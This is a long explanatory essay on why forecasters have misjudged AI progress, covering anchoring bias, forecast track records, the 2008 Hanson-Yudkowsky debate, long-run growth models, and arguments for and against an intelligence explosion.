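In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman described the most famous anchoring experiment. They spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw a 10 and 45 percent among people who saw a 65, although everyone knew the wheel had nothing to do with the answer.

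Tversky and Kahneman also gave school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 512 for students who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 and 2,250 for those who saw the same numbers in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably they multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little for the rest, much as people do when they continue a growing series. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* draws on this result to test whether people extrapolate better when a series falls. People did better with falling series, but only about a quarter of those who worked with numbers got the answer right. The falling cost of a fixed AI task may therefore be easier to extrapolate than the rising ability of the best model.

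The basic anchoring effect is reliable. Klein and colleagues repeated four anchoring questions in 2014 with over 6,000 people in 36 samples, and found larger effects than the original study had. Results are weaker when nobody asks people to compare the anchor with the answer. Critcher and Gilovich reported in 2008 that people expected to spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17, but later attempts to reproduce effects of this kind found little or nothing. Nobody asks forecasters to compare AI with their daily lives before they answer either, so if ordinary life influences them, they must bring it to mind themselves. People can supply their own anchors in this way. For example, many Americans asked when George Washington became president start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and don't move far enough towards the right answer, 1789.

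Yudkowsky's example of floods fits the diagnosis more closely. A companion to his 2008 chapter on AI, in the same Oxford volume, cites research on people who lived on flood plains. They treated the worst flood they remembered as an upper limit and prepared only for floods up to that size. The geographer Robert Kates, who studied them in the early 1960s, called them "prisoners of their experience". Dams and levees could increase the damage from rare large floods, because people took fewer precautions once the small floods stopped.

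Lived experience misled the flood-plain residents even though their own homes were at stake. But a house may lack flood protection for other reasons, such as a lack of money or the hope of government relief. The residents also disregarded a danger that engineers could estimate from rainfall and river records. No comparable records exist for machines that are more intelligent than people, so a skeptic about AI isn't ignoring a known frequency.

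### Forecasts that were too low

No experiment has tested AI skeptics directly, so the best evidence comes from forecasts of AI that were later checked against events. A 2022 tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, including experts on AI and other risks and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on short-term questions. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute compared their answers with what happened. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent.

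Superforecasters also assigned probabilities of 7 to 20 percent to the results that language models later achieved on three benchmarks, while experts assigned 21 to 44 percent. The same advances in language models lay behind all four failures, so they weren't independent. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes further errors in contests that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Benchmark scores fell in "the far right tail" of what both experts and superforecasters had predicted. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, while superforecasters still guessed too low.

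The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their median answer was 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of these prize problems that its AI had found, with a computer-checked proof. Even Todd, who had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

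The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. Late in 2025, its median expert expected AI to score 14 percent on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent almost as soon as the survey closed. The next spring, the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median answers of about three and a half hours. A model from Anthropic reached three hours and six minutes while the survey was still open.

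### Forecasts that were too high

Overestimates of AI progress go back to the start of the field. In the late 1950s, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". Good also overestimated progress when he expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

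AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that checks AI predictions, provides more recent examples. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions and marked four as missed. Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and Elon Musk had expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code by 2025, which has since come true inside Anthropic, but later than he predicted. The site deliberately collects the most prominent predictions, so its failure rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

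The AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, is a better test because it contains many dated numbers. In it, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario and found that progress on its quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to 75 percent in July 2026, a pace at which a year of predicted progress takes sixteen months. In August, the AI Futures Project put the figure at 70 to 90 percent. Even this scenario was too low in places, such as its prediction that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's annual rate was around $65 billion.

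In Todd's comparison, the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Events they expected within six months mostly took six to eighteen months. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked an earlier survey in which 352 AI researchers had predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years after the survey, it judged their answers to be "just right" overall.

The older failures were mostly about machines matching people at everything, while the recent underestimates mostly concern tests with checkable answers. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds a similar divide within one forecaster's record. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote a scenario that ran to 2026. Its technical predictions largely held up, but most of its political and cultural ones did not.

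### Whether anchoring explains the errors

If people underestimate AI because they anchor on ordinary life, people who already expect AI to transform the world should not make this error. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* can help check this. It analyses survey answers from 421 people at the start of 2025, half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

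| Question about the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software problems | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
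| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks, far better than forecasters in the 2022 tournament. That fits the diagnosis, though they were also forecasting only a year ahead. But within the group, those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. The group as a whole also underestimated revenue by almost half, although few people expected more from AI than they did.

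Part of the revenue error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was months out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If forecasters had applied the same growth to that figure, they would have predicted about $22 billion, so the old number explains roughly 40 percent of the shortfall. This could be textbook anchoring, but on a number on the survey form rather than on ordinary human experience. The rest of the shortfall arose because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, when many forecasters expected it to double or triple.

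Forecasters' errors about other technologies don't fit this diagnosis well. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters expected too much change in climate technology. Experts predicted that machines would be removing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters seem to be cautious about new technology in general. They predicted slower change than experts did in both climate technology and AI, which made them more accurate about carbon removal and less accurate about AI.

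Caution of this kind is often sensible. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants in the tournament did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. People who have learned from hundreds of such questions to expect little change will usually be right, but they will do badly in the rare field that is changing quickly. They will seem unable to imagine a different world, though they are applying a rule that has usually worked.

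*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found that participants in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, so exponential growth bias should have made forecasts of it too low as well.

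Poor questions account for some of the apparent error. The programming test that the expert panel got wrong had only 15 problems in the relevant set, so a score of 33 percent means five correct answers, and the experts' forecast of 14 percent means about two. Wording can also move long-range forecasts by decades. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The date for a 50 percent chance that machines could carry out every occupation was 2116. A single anchor in ordinary experience could not explain a 69-year gap between the answers to two such similar questions.

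Todd's account of his own errors points to another cause. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was reasonable, but the new trend continued. He also misread benchmark scores early in their rise, when going from 2 to 4 percent can reflect as much progress as going from 10 to 20. That is a form of exponential growth bias, and it affected him even though he thinks about AI for a living. By the end of 2025 he had corrected for both errors.

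The best evidence for some kind of anchoring is that forecasters keep revising in the same direction. Forecasters who have taken full account of the evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next, because they would already have made any revision they could foresee. Yet fast progress on benchmarks surprised forecasters in 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026. In the panel, superforecasters' average rating of AI's likely effect on society by 2040 rose from 7.5 to 7.9 on a ten-point scale in nine months, and experts' rose from 7.9 to 8.1. A few years of correlated surprises could be bad luck, but it seems more likely that forecasters adjust too slowly.

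It is less clear whether they adjust from last year's trend, their own previous forecast, or something else. Ordinary life is an unlikely starting point for this panel, because its experts give a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as the invention of agriculture. Superforecasters were more cautious than experts in 2022, but by the spring of 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than experts did. The general public, who know least about AI, said 2037. If ordinary experience holds back any group's forecasts, it probably holds back the public's, but unfamiliarity with the data would have the same effect.

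An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could ask some forecasters to describe a normal day before they forecast AI, show others a chart of economic growth since farming began, and give the rest no introduction. If skeptics anchor on ordinary experience, describing a normal day should lower the forecasts, especially among people who have no other argument for expecting little change.

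### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Even if the experiment showed that skeptics rely heavily on ordinary experience, their conclusion could still be correct. Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. For example, a flood plain resident who expects no great flood this year only because there was none last year will usually be right.

Believers in rapid change have biases and interests too. AI companies raise money on the promise of extraordinary products, and people who have spent years warning about superintelligence have reputations that depend on it. Fisher and Severini record how freely people in debates about AI explain away one another's views. Critics accuse Kurzweil of religious thinking. In the related dispute over whether advanced AI will be good or bad, the investor Marc Andreessen divides pessimists into naive ideologues and self-interested opportunists,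 while Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace optimism to a political ideology. Hinton attributes the disagreement to temperament and describes himself as "mildly depressed". Even if all these explanations are accurate, a forecaster learns nothing from them about the returns to AI research.

Bias affects how much other people should learn from an opinion. A forecaster might give an intelligence explosion a 30 percent chance and then hear that most experts doubt it. If there is a 90 percent chance that most experts would doubt an explosion when none is coming, and a 30 percent chance that they would when one is, the forecaster should drop to about 12 percent. But if experts anchor so strongly on ordinary life that the chance is 90 percent either way, their doubt is not evidence for or against an explosion, and the forecaster should return to 30 percent but not go higher.

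Justifying a higher estimate requires a measured error in past forecasts. If a group's dates have usually been too late by a known factor, forecasters can correct for it, much as Todd suggests stretching company leaders' timetables. But a correction learned on benchmarks may not carry over to an intelligence explosion. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on questions that have since resolved had almost no correlation with their views of long-term risks, including those from AI.

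The diagnosis also becomes impossible to disprove if its defenders treat every argument a skeptic offers as a cover for anchoring on ordinary experience. One fair test is whether skeptics change their minds when the evidence for their stated reason changes. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, passes this test. A year earlier he had doubted that language models could match the best human forecasters, because they seemed poor at producing insights near the limits of human knowledge. He withdrew the objection after they began to solve open mathematical problems and rank among the leaders in forecasting competitions. Someone who replaced each failed objection with a new one and never changed a forecast would fit the diagnosis much better.

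The claim that skeptics anchor on ordinary human experience can count against a bare feeling that some future is too strange to happen, and against surveys that mostly collect such feelings. Arguments about diminishing returns or scarce chips have to be answered on their merits. Forecasters can also check themselves for this anchoring by writing down the level at which they expect AI to stop improving and what they think will stop it there.

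## Which precedents to reason from, and the skeptics' other grounds

Forecasters who stop treating ordinary life as the standard still have to compare AI with something. They usually pick a reference class, a set of past cases they consider similar to AI, and the choice can determine the forecast. AI should change society gradually if it is like earlier software, but it could change almost everything if it is like the arrival of humans or of farming. Some people think no past case is similar enough, so forecasters have to reason from the mechanism itself.

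### The 2008 debate

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly. They agreed that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact and would probably arrive within a century. They disagreed most about whether a single AI could go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

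Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools for making tools. Each better tool helps improve the others, and the company keeps its improvements secret until it can dominate most industries at once. The closest real case Hanson knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public a computer mouse for the first time, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

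Hanson argued that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. Competitors also copy one another. He thought these were the reasons no single group had dominated farming or industry as completely as one early form of life seems to have displaced all others. He expected AI to follow the pattern of farming and industry.

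Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak for a fair comparison, because too little of what the team produced came back quickly as an input. A mouse makes an engineer's work easier but doesn't make the engineer cleverer. More generally, he argued that the right way to forecast depends on the problem. The parts of a moon rocket behave so predictably that engineers can calculate a flight nobody has made. A construction project resembles many earlier ones, so the record of past delays is a better guide than the builder's plan. But when the underlying causes change, past cases can mislead. Then the best anyone can do is trace the new causes and draw rough conclusions where the evidence is lopsided. Yudkowsky called this the "weak inside view" and applied it to AI.

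Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's law, the observation that the capacity of computer chips doubles about every two years. That trend depended on human engineers, whose brains ran at the same speed throughout. If minds that think a million times as fast took over the engineering, he would expect chips to improve faster, though he wouldn't say by how much.

### Wrong precedents and untested abstractions

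Yudkowsky's strongest point was that resemblance is a fragile basis for prediction. We can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the fact that it killed other people, or from how the poison acts on nerves and muscles. Only the second method would work if nobody had ever drunk hemlock. Similarly, a trend in technology can stop applying when someone replaces whatever was producing it.

Hanson answered that people who reason about causes also simplify, and can choose the wrong simplification. The weight of a hammer matters to a carpenter, its price to a shopkeeper and its colour to someone hanging it on a wall, so no feature is essential for every purpose. He therefore argued that forecasters should prefer simplifications that many people have tested on many cases. Hanson took his from the economics of growth, which thousands of researchers had worked on for decades, whereas Yudkowsky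 had mostly devised his own, which few others used.

Each method has a weakness. Hanson grouped self-improving AI with human brains, farming and industry because all of them could speed up growth. Yudkowsky objected that putting AI in this group comes close to assuming the conclusion. Yudkowsky admitted that he had never thought of checking his own theory against past growth rates until Hanson raised it, and a theory that predicts only faster growth is hard to prove wrong. He also couldn't name a historical case in which reasoning from new causes had beaten extrapolation.

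Neither foresaw how developers would build today's AI. They named two feasible approaches, writing an AI by hand and copying a human brain into a computer, and Hanson guessed that copied brains would come first. Developers instead trained neural networks on enormous amounts of data. Hanson has so far been closer to the truth about who would benefit, since several rival companies have advanced together, drawing on ideas from thousands of researchers. But people did most of the research in those years, so this record is weak evidence about what would happen once AI did it.

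### Growth over more than a lifetime

Hanson relied most on economic history, which looks very different over a lifetime than over several thousand years. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, but growth in world output has accelerated greatly over the past 10,000 years. Everyone alive today has known only the steady period, which makes up 1.5 percent of the longer one.

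The essay *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, starting from the year 0. The first doubling took about 1,000 years. The next seven, ending in 1975, took about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. Under exponential growth, every doubling would take the same time. Since 1975, doublings have taken longer again, first about 20 years and then more than 20.

Population explains much of this. For most of history, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output further. As countries grew richer, families began having fewer children, so higher output no longer led to more people. Davidson argues that this change, combined with economic theories in which growth funds new technology, can explain both the long acceleration and the recent steadiness.

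If Davidson is right, growth has been steady because extra output no longer produces many extra people to do research. AI could restore the link, since a company can spend its revenue on chips that run more AI researchers. A forecaster who expects steady growth to continue therefore needs a reason to think AI won't restore the link, or that doing so won't matter much.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divided the past into long periods of steady exponential growth separated by rare jumps to a faster rate. His estimates of world output go back two million years, and for the period before that he used the growth of the largest animal brains.

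| Growth mode | Became dominant | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal brains | About 550 million years ago | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | About 2 million BC | 224,000 years | About 150-fold |
| Farming | About 4900 BC | 909 years | About 250-fold |
| Industry | About AD 2020 | 6.3 years | About 145-fold |

If the next mode brought a similar speed-up, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Even at the slower rate, it would grow almost seven-millionfold in a year. Hanson expected growth that fast to reach physical limits within a few decades at most. In the 2008 debate, he gave a doubling time of a week to a month. In the blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, he predicted that within about a century the economy would switch, in under five years, to doubling every month or faster.

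The last row of the table is surprising because the world economy was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. He explained that industry was still gradually taking over from the older mode, so growth should keep rising towards the faster rate. The model's formula implies growth of slightly over 5 percent a year between 2000 and 2019. But Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, reports that output doubled over those 19 years, which is only 3.7 percent a year.

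Hanson also tried a simpler formula, the sum of four exponential curves. It fits the past almost as well as his preferred version, with an average error of 1.8 percent compared with 1.7 percent, but it gives doubling times for the next mode of anywhere from two and a half weeks to four years. The data therefore provide little basis for choosing between the two formulas, whose forecasts together range from 1.3 weeks to four years.

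Dates are even harder to estimate. If industry had lasted for as much growth as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Using the era of brain growth as the guide instead gives 2072.

The formulas can work well within a mode. Using only data up to 1900, the simpler one predicts 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while Hanson's preferred formula predicts 22-fold. But this doesn't test whether a new mode will arrive, and three earlier speed-ups are very few to generalise from. Hanson himself gave a 25 to 50 percent chance that the series would not continue roughly as before, and wrote in another version of the paper's abstract that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode.

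### Roodman's accelerating curve

David Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a single accelerating curve to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his model, a larger economy tends to grow at a faster percentage rate, and random shocks represent events such as plagues and wars.

He explains the acceleration with an imaginary economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to every input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. Reinvestment is now four times as large, so it raises each input from 2 to 6 over the next generation, and output rises ninefold, to 36. One generation later, each input reaches 42 and output rises 49-fold, to 1,764.

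In economist Robert Solow's standard model, technology improves at a fixed rate regardless of output, so growth settles at a steady rate. In Roodman's version, output funds better technology, much as better AI could supply more AI research.

Projected from 2019, Roodman's model reaches infinite output in a median year of 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Models like this have failed before. The 1960 population model predicted an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026, apparently as a joke. That day has passed, and the population was a little over eight billion. An accelerating curve that Hanson fitted for comparison reached infinity in 2004.

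Roodman also tested the model against history. For each date in the record from 1600 to 2019, he fitted it to the earlier data only, simulated many possible paths and checked where actual output fell among them. If the model were right, the results would be spread evenly across the simulated range. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in over 90 percent of the simulations, and all four figures since 1990 were low in the range. The model underestimated growth during the industrial revolution and has overestimated it for about half a century. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes the same conflict. Long-run trends point to massive increases in growth, but growth in recent decades has fallen far behind them.

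The early data are also very poor, since they rest on rough guesses about ancient populations. In an online discussion, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman conceded that the data may be too poor for elaborate mathematics to give more insight than verbal argument.

Long-run history therefore doesn't favour steady growth, but it can't show when the next acceleration will come. People who reject growth of 30 percent a year because the world has never seen it are using a rule that would also have ruled out today's growth in 1700. Acceleration can also end badly. When Roodman added natural resources that the economy uses up to his model, economic output shot up and then collapsed.

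### How strong the evidence has to be

Thorstad places the burden of proof on people who expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. He considers this so implausible at the outset that a few suggestive arguments, or a demonstration that it is physically possible, should hardly change anyone's mind.

The reasoning is sound if the starting probability is low. Suppose a forecaster gives an explosion a 1 percent chance, then finds evidence that is ten times more likely if an explosion is coming than if it isn't. The probability should rise to only about 9 percent. To reach 50 percent, the evidence would have to be about a hundred times more likely.

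But the starting figure depends on which precedents a forecaster uses. The past 150 years of steady growth might justify 1 percent. Someone who gave more weight to the accelerations that came with farming and industry might start at 10 percent, and the same tenfold evidence would raise that to 53 percent. A forecaster has to choose precedents before judging what is extraordinary, so the demand for extraordinary evidence can't settle which ones to use.

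Thorstad has better support for the low figure than recent economic growth, because many quantities that once grew rapidly, such as world population, later slowed. Growth over many orders of magnitude has many chances to slow in the same way. This counts heavily against intelligence growing a thousandfold, but less against an acceleration that fits several years of AI progress into a few months. Thorstad says that weaker economic claims about AI deserve serious consideration, although he finds them highly contentious. Since his paper appeared in 2024, researchers have begun to measure the feedback loop directly. Their estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold, so they don't meet Thorstad's standard, but they are much more than suggestive.

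Fisher and Severini also see a heavy burden of proof, particularly for people who call transformation inevitable. People who call it only likely have less to prove.

### Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments

Thorstad's other main contribution is a close reading of two well-known philosophical arguments for an intelligence explosion. One, by David Chalmers, relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. An AI 10 percent more intelligent than its designer could then design one at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself. Fifty such steps would multiply intelligence by at least 117.

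The argument depends heavily on the word "always." If each percentage gain were only nine tenths of the previous one (10 percent, then 9 percent, then 8.1 percent), intelligence would never exceed about 2.7 times its starting level.

Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He considers the difference in their design ability relatively small, but Turing helped design the computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that a single example from the beginning of computing, when easy ideas were plentiful, can't show that gains stay proportionate through many rounds of improvement. Chalmers also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design computers. And the machines Turing designed couldn't design anything, so his case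 isn't an example of a designer producing a better designer.

These objections succeed against the Turing example. But the thesis is stronger than an explosion requires, because gains need to stay large only until AI is far ahead of people. Whether they do depends on r, which forecasters can estimate from research records instead of anecdotes.

Bostrom's argument, in *Superintelligence*, uses a formula:

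rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

- Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the AI.
- Recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of intelligence takes.

Suppose the AI does the design work itself, so that effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to I, and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, the rate of improvement is proportional to I², and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time.

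To justify falling recalcitrance, Bostrom asks readers to suppose that AI's capacity had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which he says broadly matches Moore's law plus progress in software. But Thorstad shows that the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Doubling chip capacity is also not the same as doubling intelligence.

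Bostrom's assumption amounts to setting β to zero in the law of motion, so that ideas never get harder to find. Thorstad is right to reject it, but his figures for chips still imply high returns. Capacity doubled about 21 times over those years while research effort doubled about four times, which gives an r of roughly 5. This is fairly close to the earlier estimate of 7 for computer hardware, though AI software may have lower returns.

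Bostrom also suggests that an AI could improve rapidly by absorbing a huge body of text, such as the Library of Congress. Thorstad answers that humanity already has that library and that it has helped people only to a limited extent. Language models have since absorbed far more text than any person could read. They gained a remarkable range of abilities, but no superintelligence suddenly appeared, so Thorstad was right to doubt that particular leap.

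### Chollet on intelligence and its environment

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces a summary in which Chollet says that a brain is only one part of a larger system that includes a body, other people and a culture. He argues that the environment, rather than the brain, currently limits human intelligence, and that civilisation holds most of our intelligence and already improves itself. Mind Matters (2018) reports his conclusion that this improvement will continue at a linear pace, even with AI's help.

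Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that general intelligence does not exist.

Yudkowsky replies that the theorem is true but has little bearing on AI. He compares three ways of predicting coin flips. The first always gives heads a 73 percent chance. The second, Laplace's rule, adds one to the number of heads so far and divides by the number of flips plus two, so after four heads in a row it gives heads a chance of five in six. Laplace's rule soon does almost as well as the fixed guess on a coin that lands heads 73 percent of the time, and much better on a coin that lands heads 7 percent of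 the time. In the third, a person notices a repeating pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. If every sequence were equally likely, none of these methods would beat guessing. But patterns in the real world tend to continue, so some minds can be much more general than others.

Chollet's point about culture is harder to answer. He noted that children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human abilities, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had no reason to prepare brains for situations that never arose, and that people have learned to drive cars and fly aircraft, though their ancestors had neither. He also pointed to the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Human masters learn from centuries of recorded games and from other players, but the program surpassed them after three days of playing against itself.

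Go suits that reply unusually well, because its rules are exact and a computer can play millions of games and determine who won each. In medicine or politics, a learner has to wait for real-world results. AI's recent record partly supports Chollet, since progress has been fastest where a program can check the answer. But the same record counts against "impossible", because AI research itself offers a good deal of quick feedback.

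The steady pace of past science doesn't show what would happen if progress in AI also increased the supply of researchers. When the number of human researchers grows by a constant percentage, the law of motion predicts steady progress whether r is high or low. METR's finding that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before is more direct evidence, and it contradicts a strictly linear pace, at least for the past year at one company.

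Chollet also observed that no single human brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than its own. That is true, but no single brain would have to, since an AI company already consists of many people, programs and computers. Yudkowsky saw no reason it should matter whether one agent or a hundred do the work.

### Institutions and the pace of effects

Some skeptics now accept most of what optimists predict about AI's abilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society. Because their position allows for so much change, anchoring on ordinary life can't easily explain it.

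Kapoor and colleagues place their view on a chart whose two axes measure how seriously a person takes AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to using it. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. People in the opposite corner treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously and complain that few others do.

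Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may greatly speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to check for harm. Suppose a drug takes two years to discover and eight to test. Instant discovery would cut the total from ten years to eight, and only faster testing could bring it down to five. They think the analysis should begin with this testing bottleneck, and they ask whether computer simulation or regulatory reform could shorten the trials safely.

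Narayanan and Kapoor had set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word did not mean unimportant. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that the essay has significant flaws and is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The claim about popularity, like the charge of anchoring, proposes a reason people hold a belief and does not address the argument about clinical trials.

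A more serious reply is that institutions don't restrain everything equally. An AI company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals, courts or schools to change, so the feedback loop could speed up inside a few companies while most of the economy barely changed. Some harms don't depend on adoption either. A criminal can use AI to break into the computers of a hospital that hasn't adopted it. Kapoor and colleagues' position is therefore stronger as a forecast of benefits and economic growth than as a reason to expect slow progress in AI or few dangers from it.

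They don't use it to dismiss recursive self-improvement, which they want to measure. Most existing tests use tasks whose results are easy to verify, and they see a widening gap between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. In their first trials, AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models.

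### Reasoning without a close precedent

The two sides of the 2008 debate were easier to combine than they seemed. Yudkowsky summarised his thesis as a curve that stays flat if feedback is below a certain threshold and shoots upwards if it is above. Hanson wanted the concepts to come from the economics of growth. The law of motion fits both views, because it has a threshold at r = 1 and economists developed it for ordinary growth. Forecasters can use it to reason about something new with an equation already tested on older cases.

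For that to work, the forecaster first has to state the mechanism. Otherwise, nobody can tell which evidence would count against the forecast. The mechanism also shows when a trend is likely to break. If human engineers produce a trend and AI is about to replace them, the forecaster can no longer simply extend it. The writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge took the opposite approach in 1983. According to Fisher and Severini, he argued that we could be more certain of the singularity than of the processes that would cause it, which he thought were unpredictable and "not important".

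Each part of the mechanism should also correspond to something people can measure. The returns to research, the share of research tasks AI can do and how far AI labour can replace computing power are all uncertain, but researchers can improve the estimates. They cannot yet measure whether a system is "a thousand times more intelligent".

The ranges need to cover doubt about the model as well as its inputs. Hanson's two formulas give similar results for the past but vastly different forecasts, so the range from either one alone would be far too narrow. Forecasters can also combine methods. If a model of the feedback loop gives a 60 percent chance of acceleration and a comparison with past technologies gives 5 percent, a forecaster who trusts both equally would average them to get about 33 percent.

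Finally, some of the predictions should be ones that could soon be proved wrong. A claim about the economy of 2100 can't be checked for decades. The disputes over AI can be tested much sooner, and the table lists a possible test for each position.

| Position | Result within a few years that would count against it |
| --- | --- |
| Hanson: gains spread among many competitors | One company uses AI-led research to pull far ahead of its rivals and stays there |
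| Yudkowsky: AI researchers speed up progress | AI takes over most research tasks, but progress is no faster than when people did them |
| Thorstad: improvements soon become too hard to find | Software keeps doubling in less and less time on a fixed amount of computing power |
| Chollet: the environment limits intelligence | AI improves just as fast in fields with slow, ambiguous feedback as in mathematics |
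| Kapoor and colleagues: institutions set the pace | AI greatly shortens the time from discovery to treatment before anyone reforms drug testing |

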